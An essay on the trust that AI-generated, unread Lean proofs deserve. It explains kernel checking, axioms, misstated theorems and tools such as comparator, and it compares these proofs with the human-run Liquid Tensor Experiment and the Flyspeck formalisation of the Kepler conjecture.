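# How much trust an unread Lean proof adds: AI-generated proofs compared with the Liquid Tensor Experiment

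## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People or AI systems first write the proof, the theorem and the definitions in a formal language, which mathematicians call formalisation. Proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL Light and Lean. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular among mathematicians. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, dates from 2017 and holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). People review each contribution to Mathlib before it goes in.

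Until recently formalisation was slow manual work. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, unsure of one of his own theorems, asked others to check it in a proof assistant. They finished this project, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022. By 2026 AI systems could formalise existing proofs (autoformalisation) and write new ones directly in Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, as 17 million lines of Lean that no person had read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressing full confidence that the proof was correct.

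A certificate is formal code that someone offers as evidence for a theorem, and it is unread if no person has read the proof in it. How much confidence an unread certificate should add, and in what, depends on what the proof assistant checks.

### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line gives the theorem a name. The formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean's language, comes between the colon and `:=`. Here it is 1 + 1 = 2. Everything after `by` is the proof, which in this case is the single command `rfl`. The name is short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself. Lean users call such commands tactics. A serious proof uses many of them, and some tactics run long automatic searches.

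Running a tactic produces a proof term, an expression in a smaller and plainer language that spells out the whole derivation. Lean passes the proof term to the kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether to accept the proof. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and checks that it matches the formal statement. In the example, the proof term shows that 2 equals 2. The kernel computes 1 + 1, gets 2, and finds that the types match. If the statement were 1 + 1 = 3, they would not match, and Lean would report an error.

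This division of labour is the main reason to take unread proofs seriously. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains that nobody needs to trust the tactics, however complicated, because a faulty tactic can at worst produce a proof term that the kernel rejects. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) extend the point to AI and compare it with cryptography, where an untrusted party produces a certificate and a small trusted program verifies it. The kernel runs the same check whether a professor, a search program or a language model found the proof.

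The kernel accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof. Mathematics in Lean ordinarily uses three, which are listed in the 2025 Lean manual. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. When objects are sorted into classes, `Quot.sound` makes related objects count as the same. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. Anyone may declare further axioms, but a proof that uses them establishes its theorem only if they are true. In a discussion of how outsiders can make their Lean proofs credible, Rute (2025) wrote that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

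A Lean proof can also assume a result without declaring an axiom, by using the placeholder `sorry`. People write it where they mean to fill in a proof later, and Lean lets them continue with a warning. The beginner's introduction *The Math Is Haunted* shows a theorem that 2 = 2 whose entire proof is `sorry`, and Lean would accept 2 = 3 in the same way. The risk comes when a theorem depends on a `sorry` in another file. The official Lean Language Reference notes in *Validating a Lean Proof* that the editor still shows the blue check marks that ordinarily mean a theorem has gone through. The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap, because Lean records every use of `sorry` as an axiom named `sorryAx`. For a sound proof, the command should list no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

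### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, has spent years persuading mathematicians to use Lean. On 12 November 2026, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, he set out what a person should ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem, above all when an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem claimed in words?
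2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a fault in the checker?

His example for the question of statement match amounts to these few lines, apart from the choice of name and letters:

```
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the code states that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and when x = y = z = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. Fermat's Last Theorem, which the statement resembles, is about positive whole numbers, so requiring x, y and z to be greater than zero would repair it. Lean still compiles the faulty version without an error, because the code only defines a statement, and a false statement can be well-formed.

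This slip is harmless in practice because the statement is false, so no proof of it will compile and anyone who tries to prove it will discover the error. A misstatement that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, since a proof of it does compile. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the even number with a requirement on a truncated difference of this sort, and the pair 3 and 3 then passed for every even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels accepted the proof, but an exact check of 999,998 even numbers found the pair wrong for all but one. The kernels made no mistake,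 because the statement they checked was true, but it was trivial and had almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

Compiling means running all the code through Lean. This is a formality for a short file but can be difficult for a large project. Buzzard describes trying to compile the 13 million lines that Anthropic generated to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code can in principle delete files as it runs. Then his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

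The third question still matters after the code has compiled, because a person reads source text while the kernel checks what Lean has made of that text, and someone can make the two differ. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives two methods: changing a definition deep in the files where no referee will look, and using characters that look like familiar symbols but are different ones. A tool called comparator guards against this. A trusted person first writes a short file containing only the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends it whenever a proof may be malicious, and includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. This is a precaution about unread code and doesn't imply that any AI system has malicious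 intent.

The last question is whether the proof checker has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. Lean's developers repaired one in its proof checker, called the kernel, in July 2026, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The usual protection is to export the proof and check it again with several separately written programs. A public collection now contains 36 such checkers, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Even when several of them accept a proof, trusting it still requires a few assumptions, chiefly that Lean's logic is consistent and that the checkers do not share a bug.

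Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the compiling, comparing and re-checking and get the same result. Checking that the formal statement matches what a mathematician meant takes a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics, because no program can make that comparison.

### An unread proof and an unread statement

"Nobody has read it" can therefore mean that nobody has read the proof or that nobody has read the formal statement, and much of the argument about AI-generated proofs depends on which is meant. A formal statement may take two lines while its proof takes millions. If competent people have read the two lines and every definition behind them, leaving the proof unread carries fairly low risk. Strange or badly named definitions inside the proof do no damage if the formal statement does not use them, because the kernel checks only that an unbroken chain of valid steps leads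 to the statement.

An unread statement has no such protection. The kernel will have confirmed something, and nobody will know what.

How hard a statement is to read depends mostly on what Mathlib already contains. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers and powers. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs objects that Mathlib does not yet define, and Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that a recent attempt just to state it took more than 10,000 lines of new code. A reader has to go through all of that code to check that the Lean statement matches the conjecture. Buzzard adds that a human Lean expert usually finds it easy to compare a Lean statement with the original, so the Hodge conjecture should not be treated as typical.

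There is less to gain from reading the proofs themselves. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's AI-written Lean projects with Mathlib and found that the AI proofs contain many unnecessary intermediate claims. Forty per cent of the AI proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without, against 13 per cent in Mathlib. Mathematicians read a proof partly for its intermediate claims, which usually contain the ideas. If many of those claims are unnecessary, it is understandable that people don't read such code.

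### Five things a check might lead someone to trust

Hearing that Lean has accepted a proof may make a person more confident in five things: the formal statement, the theorem as stated in words, the written argument, the producer's other claims, and their own understanding of why the theorem holds. Lean's check supports some of these much more than others.

The trust an unread Lean proof adds applies most directly to the formal statement. If the code compiles, comparator finds a match, the axioms are the standard ones, and several independent checkers agree, there is little reason to doubt that the formal statement has been proved. That trust extends to the theorem as worded in the paper's abstract or the press release only as far as somebody has established that the two statements say the same thing.

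Lean code may come with a written argument, which is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why the Lean version need not be a translation of that argument, though people readily assume it is. An AI system that has to turn a written proof into Lean is normally counted as successful once Lean accepts any proof of the theorem. If the written proof contains an error, the system can avoid the error by proving the theorem another way. The theorem is then true and formally proved, but the written proof is still wrong.

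Formalising a written argument can test it if the person doing so follows the argument's own route. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes an example. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had a sixty-page manuscript purporting to show that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to look for the error and suggested Lean. Fukui spent months rebuilding the argument there, with AI agents doing most of the typing. The early cases went through, but the general step did not. It required that certain expressions never take a square value, while the manuscript had relied on the weaker fact that they are not squares as polynomials. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean did not identify the mistake, but Fukui had to state the missing claim as a separate hypothesis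 and could then see that the manuscript contained no proof of it. A system that is free to prove a theorem by any route does not test the written argument in this way.

People who publish a certificate usually make other claims too, for example that the paper's remaining results hold, that the theorem is new, or that an AI found the proof without help. Lean checks none of these claims. A long run of passing certificates might justify some confidence in a producer's uncertified work, as a good record does for a human author, but not if the producer formalised only the results it was surest of.

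The kernel accepts or rejects a proof without explaining it. The proof term contains the entire derivation, so in some sense it contains the reasons, but a person has to work to extract them. How much that matters depends on what proofs are for, which people have long disputed. It matters at least to anyone who wants to use the method on another problem.

### How mathematicians trust proofs without a machine

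A proof assistant's certificate should be compared with the ordinary way mathematicians check proofs, which is much looser than outsiders tend to assume. Authors check their own work, show drafts to colleagues and present the argument in seminars, where specialists interrupt with questions. A journal then sends the paper to a referee. Later, other mathematicians build on the result, and if it is wrong, they may eventually find that it conflicts with other results.

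Most mathematicians who build on a published result never check its proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no researcher can verify every result that new work needs, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove classify what mathematicians take from the literature in this way as knowledge by testimony.

Greiffenhagen (2024) reports in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, a sociological study, that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes, even though refereeing is supposed to support the testimony. A result is often accepted only some time after publication, once it has stood the test of time and others have used it. In an earlier article, Greiffenhagen (2023) found that editors at the top journals first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on a paper's importance,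 and send only the papers that pass to someone who checks whether they are correct. Fukui cites the mathematician Nathanson's harsher judgement that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed.

Refereeing can work very well. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed a year later. Few papers get such expert readers and so much attention from mathematicians.

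A referee and a kernel also check different things. The referee reads the written argument, uses it to judge the theorem as worded, and usually comes away understanding something. The kernel checks only whether the proof term proves the formal statement, without using the written argument. A certificate can therefore be far more reliable than a referee's report about one matter and worthless about another, so it would be a mistake to rank the two on a single scale.

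Neither safeguard helps if nobody applies it. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician of his generation, found years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong and that another of his well-known papers made a false claim. According to Fukui, the errors survived because no one checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Voevodsky concluded that only computers could guarantee correctness at scale, and he spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

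## The Liquid Tensor Experiment, 2020 to 2022

Voevodsky's errors survived because readers trusted the author. Peter Scholze, a number theorist in Bonn who won the Fields Medal in 2018, worried that the same could happen with a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. On 5 December 2020 he published *Liquid tensor experiment* (Scholze, 2020) on Buzzard's Xena blog, challenging people to check the theorem in a proof assistant.

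### What the theorem is for

The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, a framework that Clausen and Scholze began to develop in 2018 to replace topological spaces. Topological spaces are the standard way to describe which points lie near one another without measuring distances, but they combine badly with algebra. For example, the real numbers can be treated as a space with their usual nearness, or as one in which every number is isolated from the others. Sending each number in the isolated version to itself in the usual version pairs the numbers one to one. In algebra, this normally means that the two objects are the same, but here they differ in which numbers lie near one another. Many algebraic methods stop working because of cases like this.

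Clausen and Scholze instead build spaces out of profinite sets, in which no point touches any other. Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* (2026) compares them to fine dust. Infinite decimal expansions form a profinite set. Gluing together each pair of expansions that represent the same number, such as 0.4999… and 0.5, turns this set into the ordinary continuous line.

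A framework for analysis also needs a notion of completeness, which guarantees that suitable infinite sums have an answer. Clausen and Scholze found one that worked well for the number systems of number theory but reduced the real numbers to zero. For the real numbers they invented a different notion, the liquid vector space. The theorem in the challenge is what makes it work:

Let p′ and p be real numbers with 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1. Let S be a profinite set, V a p-Banach space, and M the space of p′-measures on S. Then Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

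A p-Banach space is a complete space of vectors in which doubling a vector multiplies its size by 2ᵖ instead of 2. A p′-measure gives positive or negative weights to the parts of S. The sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power p′, is bounded. The Ext groups describe the ways to combine two objects into a larger one, other than placing them side by side. When these groups are all zero, the measures and V can be combined only by placing them side by side.

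Powers below 1 cause much of the difficulty. When p = ½, for example, the size of a point (x, y) in the plane is √|x| + √|y|. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), has size about 1.41. The points of size at most 1 therefore do not form a convex shape, and much of classical analysis depends on convexity. Clausen and Scholze had hoped to use only ordinary measures, where p = 1, but had to give this up because two well-behaved spaces can combine into one that lacks convexity.

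Liquid vector spaces let mathematicians replace many arguments about limits and estimates with algebra. In their lecture notes *Condensed Mathematics and Complex Geometry*, Clausen and Scholze (2022) set out to use these spaces to reprove several central theorems about complex manifolds, including Serre duality. The hard estimates are in the proof of the main theorem on liquid vector spaces, and people who use that theorem need not look at them.

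Scholze most wanted to secure a broader theorem, that liquid vector spaces as a class behave well under the usual operations of algebra. He wrote that it follows from the statement about Ext groups by a step that was not quite obvious but very safe. The challenge covered only the Ext statement, so readers still relied on his word for that step.

### How sure Scholze was

Scholze found the proof during one week in July 2019. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) reports that he worked almost entirely in his head. He finished on the Friday, while hungover, because he did not think he could rebuild the argument after the weekend. He wrote it down that November, and a year later he still had what he called small lingering doubts. He wrote in the challenge that "being 99.9% sure is not enough" because so much was to rest on the theorem.

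He thought nobody else had dared to look at the details of the proof. Study groups in many countries were working through his lectures on condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before reaching it. Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher at Freiburg, had organised one of these groups for the first set of lecture notes, and told Quanta Magazine that he didn't think anyone in it had understood all the details.

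The argument was also easy to get wrong. It requires choosing a long series of constants, each of which may depend only on those already chosen. If a single estimate is worse than the author believes, the later choices may become impossible. Scholze described the central statement as repeating the form "for every … there is …" three times, and thought it might be the most logically involved statement he had ever proved.

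Expert readers might not have noticed a mistake. Scholze recalled that he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later, his apparently complete proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture, a problem in arithmetic geometry, convinced some top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

His last worry was that a mistake could go unnoticed after publication, because he expected others to use the theorem without reading its proof. Later results were also unlikely to contradict the theorem and expose the mistake, because its first applications were new proofs of theorems already known to be true.

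Commelin wanted to take on the formalisation, but he expected it to take a year or more and feared that nobody would care. He told Quanta Magazine that he imagined finishing after two years and hearing, "Wow, we already knew this, Peter proved it." People would have said this even though Scholze himself was unsure. Commelin therefore asked Scholze to explain publicly why the check was important, and Scholze did so in the post on the Xena blog.

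The fear was reasonable, since mathematicians usually accept results from trusted authors without checking them, and few authors are more trusted than Scholze. Scholze gave them a reason to care about the check when he announced that he was not certain.

### From lecture notes to Lean

Three days after the post, Commelin opened a public channel on Zulip, the discussion board for Lean users, and invited Scholze to join. Scholze had told him that Theorem 9.4 in his lecture notes, which contains the delicate estimates, was the main technical ingredient he was unsure of. Commelin made it the first target. He took a month to write just the statement in Lean, then opened the work to everyone.

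The volunteers worked from a blueprint, a version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language whose steps link to the corresponding Lean code. Patrick Massot wrote the blueprint software, and he and Commelin edited and expanded Scholze's lecture notes to make the *Blueprint for the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Scholze, 2023). A diagram shows which steps depend on which others, so volunteers could see what was still missing and choose something they knew how to prove.

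The placeholder `sorry`, which is a hazard in a finished proof, was the main tool for dividing up the work. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, give this line as an example:

```
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

A Lean declaration in the project states that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, which roughly means that the normal tools of algebra apply to them, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Others could use the fact immediately. Commelin and Topaz call this mathematical debt, and Lean tracks all of it. Someone would later replace the `sorry` with a proof, or split it into several smaller ones for others to prove. In the chat thread *lessons learned*, which Commelin (2021) started after the first half, Damiano Testa named the list of unproved lemmas as one of the project's driving forces.

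Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, joined this way in May 2021, when he saw Commelin's request for a proof of Gordan's lemma, a result close to his own work in combinatorial geometry. He spent a week writing the proof in Lean and did not need to understand condensed mathematics. In his talk *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (Commelin, 2022), Commelin counted about fifteen contributors to the whole project, somewhat fewer than the twenty or so who had formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

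Scholze was on Zulip throughout and answered questions about the proof. A chat thread from 10 March 2021, *9.5 => 9.4 pain* (Commelin, 2021), shows a typical difficulty. Commelin could not prove a statement as the team had coded it. The argument needed two constructions to match exactly in size, but one used a general-purpose definition from Lean's algebra library that does not guarantee an exact match. Commelin substituted a more explicit construction and had the proof about four hours after first reporting the problem. That evening Scholze asked whether some of the maps had really increased sizes, because he would have expected the two sides to agree exactly. Commelin answered that he had needed to make a change but that it had no mathematical content.

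Scholze was right to ask his question, because when a proof fails in Lean, the fault may be in the coding or in the mathematics, and the error message looks much the same either way. Only someone who knows the argument can tell which it is. Scholze, who had written the argument, was reading the discussion.

Commelin finished the Lean proof of Theorem 9.4 on 29 May 2021, and the team announced the result in June.

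The full theorem took another year. Theorem 9.4 concerns fairly concrete objects, and to get from there to a statement about Ext groups, the team had to build a good deal of abstract algebra that Lean still lacked. According to the Lean community's progress report *Liquid Tensor Experiment: an update*, Scott Morrison contributed a definition of Ext to Mathlib, Adam Topaz proved the fact behind the `sorry` quoted above, and Filippo Nuccio worked on the spaces of measures. The team finished on 14 July 2022 during a workshop at ICERM, a mathematics institute in the United States. In the chat thread *blogpost*, where Commelin (2022) drafted the announcement, Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines of code containing 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions. He also set up an automatic test to check that the main theorem stayed free of `sorry`.

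### What turned up along the way

Scholze reviewed the first half of the project in a second post on the Xena blog, *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, dated 5 June 2021. He concluded that the written proof was correct, apart from the usual slight imprecisions. Commelin later quoted the post at length in *Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2023), a talk about the project as a case study in the epistemology of proof.

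Two of these were the kind he had feared. One was a subtlety about quotient norms, which measure size after treating some vectors as zero. "One day I was sweating a little bit," he wrote, although the repair was very minor. The other concerned a hypothesis in one of the lemmas and was also easy to correct, but Scholze remarked that the proof might have failed if some step had needed constants quite different from those he had claimed.

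These findings are modest for the amount of work, as one would expect when the proof's author was already 99.9 per cent sure of it. His remaining doubt was well placed, since both slips were in the part he had pointed to. An ordinary referee might have caught them or might have accepted the constants without checking them.

The project also simplified the proof. The original relied on Breen–Deligne resolutions, which break a group into simpler pieces, and the proof that these exist uses results from homotopy theory that nobody had formalised. While looking for a way around this, the team found that an easier construction had the properties they needed. For the full theorem they used one due to the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, together with a lemma that, as far as they knew, was new. They began looking for the change to save work in Lean, but it also improves the mathematics and can be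 used in a pen-and-paper proof.

Scholze says that he also learned why his own proof worked. The proof first replaces the real numbers with power series that have whole-number coefficients, much as a decimal expansion replaces a real number with a string of digits. When he wrote the challenge, he did not understand why this step was necessary, and he asked whether anyone could avoid it. The volunteers later needed Gordan's lemma, and to prove it they had to formalise a substantial amount of convex geometry. Seeing so much of it made Scholze realise that the purpose of the step is to turn a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers.

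He might have noticed this without Lean, but he had known the proof for almost two years and had not. The insight came from watching people spell out a lemma that a paper would have cited. He could not have learned it from Lean's acceptance of the finished code alone.

In the same post, Scholze was asked who besides its authors now understood the proof, and he replied, "I guess the computer does, as does Johan Commelin." Commelin said in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* that his attempts to understand the proof on paper had "all failed dramatically". Scholze himself could not hold all the objects in his head at once when he was looking for the proof, and he suspected that readers had the same trouble. Lean kept track of the side conditions and exact hypotheses, so Commelin could concentrate on one lemma at a time, and his understanding grew as the project went on. In July 2021 Commelin wrote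 a ten-page summary for human readers, with two pages on Theorem 9.4, and posted it in the chat thread *summary of proof* (Commelin, 2021), where Scholze sent corrections within two hours.

### Testing the definitions

By July 2022 Lean had accepted a theorem ending in `Ext i (ℳ_{p'} S) V ≅ 0`, which closely resembles the statement in Scholze's post. The resemblance proves little, because the team chose the notation and could have made almost anything look that way. After the project ended, its members joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to always be zero, which would have made the theorem true but worthless.

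Commelin takes his account of the problem from Robert Pollack's 1997 paper *How to believe a machine-checked proof*, which separates trust in the hardware, in the software and in the formal statement. He takes the first two for granted and concentrates on the statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a careful person can read every definition, and a paranoid one can also look for deceptive notation and invisible characters. A reader can't do this for the liquid theorem, because its statement depends on more than a thousand definitions according to Commelin's talks, and several thousand according to Commelin and Topaz, who add that most of them come from Mathlib. Some of the intermediate statements also contain invisible characters, which the team used to trigger automation while keeping the text readable.

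Since reading everything was unrealistic, the team tested how the definitions behave. Commelin and Topaz compare the reasoning to the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. The team wrote five short files of examples, each about one object in the main theorem, for mathematicians with very little Lean experience. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* goes through these files.

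One test of the team's definition of Ext is the proof that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is a copy of ℤ/n, usually the first exercise on Ext that students do. Here ℤ/n is the numbers 0 to n − 1 with clock arithmetic, in which counting past n − 1 returns to 0. For n = 2, the elements of Ext¹ correspond to the ways to assemble two copies of ℤ/2 into a group of four elements. There are two ways: the copies can sit side by side, or they can combine into ℤ/4, a clock with four hours. Ext¹ therefore has two elements, as ℤ/2 does. If the team had defined Ext to be zero, Ext¹ would have had only one element, and Lean would have rejected the proof.

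A definition could pass this exercise and still be wrong elsewhere, so the team added a stronger test by proving that their Ext has the universal property that textbooks use to distinguish it from all other constructions of the same general type. The test of the real numbers is equally strong, since it shows that Lean's reals form an ordered field without gaps and that any other such field is a copy of them. Results like these go beyond the duck comparison because they determine the object completely, provided that the more basic terms in them mean what they should.

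For p-Banach spaces, the files confirm the unusual scaling rule that multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its size by |a|ᵖ. They also construct a specific p-Banach space from sequences of real numbers. This guards against another kind of empty result, because a theorem about all p-Banach spaces would be trivially true if Lean's definition accidentally excluded every space.

Reading these tests takes much less work than reading a thousand definitions would. But somebody still has to read them in Lean, and somebody has to know which properties of Ext are worth testing. The team published the tests with the code and invited sceptics to write more.

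After the project ended, Scholze said that checking the definitions was unfeasible in this case. He thought it easier for a human to become convinced that an argument contains enough ideas to give a proof than to be absolutely certain that every definition in the theorem is right. Commelin and Topaz take the opposite view. They argue that in ordinary mathematics people judge whether a proof is believable from indirect signs, such as whether its ideas seem strong enough and whether the experts accept it. With a formal proof, they say, people need this kind of judgement only for the definitions, so there is much less to judge.

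The disagreement probably reflects their different relationships to the proof. Scholze had invented it and could judge its ideas better than anyone. An outsider who cannot follow the estimates cannot judge those ideas but can understand an exercise about ℤ/n, so the tests offer that person more than Scholze's own method would.

### The kernel's verdict and the open process

In comments after completion, which Commelin also quotes, Scholze said his confidence in the argument changed radically during the first half of the project because he could see the team following his manuscript line by line and catching small slips as they translated it. The second half added nothing to his confidence.

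Scholze had accordingly begun teaching the applications with Clausen before the Lean proof of the full theorem was complete. The preface to their lectures on complex geometry is dated April 2022, and the Lean proof was finished three months later.

The kernel's verdict may have added to Scholze's confidence beyond what the open process gave him. In June 2021 he tied the end of his doubts to the formal verification of Theorem 9.4. He had watched the team work for months by then, but he did not declare the matter settled until Lean had accepted the whole proof of the theorem. The second half of the project is weak evidence against the verdict's importance, because Scholze said his confidence was already at 100 per cent after the first half, and the remaining year went mostly into standard algebra that he had never doubted.

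The process would hardly have happened without the kernel either. Study groups of capable people had stopped short of this proof because it was long and unpleasant. The volunteers working in Lean could not skip an estimate or leave a constant unchecked, and they always knew exactly how much was left.

Still, some of the benefits clearly came from the kernel alone or the people alone. The kernel established that no step was missing from the derivation of the formal statement, which no group of readers could have guaranteed across 90,000 lines. The people established that the formal proof of Theorem 9.4 followed Scholze's written one. They also found and repaired the slips in the manuscript, replaced a difficult construction with an easier one, wrote out the convex geometry from which Scholze realised why his argument worked, and gave outsiders a way to test the definitions. If Scholze had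 received the same 90,000 lines from a machine in December 2020, without the people's work, he would have had good evidence for a formal statement whose definitions he considered unfeasible to check, but he would not have known whether his manuscript was right.

Most of the volunteers on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, however, had not read most of the proof and trusted it because Lean accepted it. In that respect they were in the same position as a person who downloads an AI-generated certificate today. Commelin and Topaz count it as an advantage that a contributor working on one lemma did not have to remember, or even understand, the context of the whole project. Commelin called this insurance, because Lean guaranteed that the pieces would fit together. Mehta, for example, could prove Gordan's lemma and leave the homological algebra to people who knew it.

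They also knew where the code came from. People had written each part and understood what they were writing, and at least Scholze and Commelin understood how the whole argument for Theorem 9.4 worked. This knowledge matters most for the definitions. Commelin and Topaz concede that a subtle mistake in the definition of Ext could have made the theorem true for uninteresting reasons, but they consider such mistakes rare because an honest human mathematician writes a formal proof with a mental picture of the objects. That reasoning doesn't automatically apply to definitions written by an AI system, so tests like the one with ℤ/n are more important for those definitions.

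Commelin and Topaz write that once readers are confident the definitions are right, they can choose how far to dig into the proofs, because the proof assistant has checked them either way. This favours unread certificates, since reading the proofs becomes a way to learn why the theorem holds, and a person who only wants to use the theorem can skip them.

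## The Kepler conjecture: a formal proof written because referees could not finish

Scholze asked for a formal proof because he doubted his own argument. The mathematician Thomas Hales had begun one in 2003 because twelve referees had spent years checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture and given up.

Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The pyramid fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to Hsiang's work. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that the dispute made the field toxic for a few years. Because of this history, he hoped for quick publication when he and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998.

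### What the referees had to check

The proof combined about 300 pages of text with three sets of computer calculations. The text reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its near neighbours. It represents each cluster that might contradict the conjecture as a graph, a diagram in which points stand for balls and lines join balls that lie close together. One program lists every graph that a counterexample could have, of which the original list contained more than 5,000. Another program shows, graph by graph, that no real arrangement of balls can meet all the conditions. The third proves many inequalities about lengths, angles and volumes that the rest of the argument needs.

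*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) reports that Hales's own programs ran to well over 50,000 lines. Ferguson did many of the calculations with a separate 137,000 lines of code. A computer proof of the four colour theorem from the same period needed fewer than 3,000. Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. The reviewers found every specific claim they tested to be essentially correct, but the inequalities had "little internal structure", so checking some gave little help with the others.

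Mark Adams reports in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that the referees found no error in the original proof and said they were "99% certain" of it. In *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017), Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal that later published the formal proof, explained why they were not fully certain: "they just did not have the time or energy to verify everything comprehensively." The *Annals of Mathematics* published a shortened version of the original proof in 2005, and another journal published the full version in 2006.

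Scholze was worried about a specific theorem in his notes, while the referees' remaining one per cent of doubt came from the amount of material they had not checked, rather than from any particular step. A proof assistant is well suited to the referees' kind of doubt, because its checking doesn't become less reliable as a proof gets longer.

### The Flyspeck project

Hales announced the formalisation in January 2003, after the exhausted referees had stopped without certifying the proof and before it appeared in print. He writes that he wanted to bypass the referees, but he also expected formal proofs to become central to mathematics. He called the project Flyspeck, a word he found by expanding FPK, the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler".

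The team used HOL Light for most of the work and Isabelle for the list of graphs. HOL Light has a kernel of only a few hundred lines and assumes three axioms. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did much of the formalisation. Adams describes how Hales divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. Contributors could prove a lemma in any way, as long as the proof added no axioms and proved the agreed statement. Hales re-ran each submission before adding it to the project.

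The calculations needed a different approach, because the team could not simply trust the output of the original programs. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give a small example of how to rule out a graph. Suppose that two distances x and y have to satisfy all of these conditions:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

Multiplying the second condition by 1.42 and adding it to the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Finding the right multiplier can be hard, but an ordinary program can search for it, and nobody has to trust that program. HOL Light then only has to do the multiplication and addition. It ruled out 43,078 systems of inequalities this way.

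For the harder inequalities, HOL Light calculated a range that was certain to contain the value of each expression. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, a crude estimate puts x − arctan x between −0.11 and 1.22, which leaves open whether it is positive. A finer estimate puts it between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves that it is positive. When the finer method failed, the program cut the region into smaller pieces and tried again. HOL Light carried out every addition and multiplication as a logical deduction, so the work took about 5,000 processor-hours, compared with about ten for Hales's ordinary program on the same inequalities.

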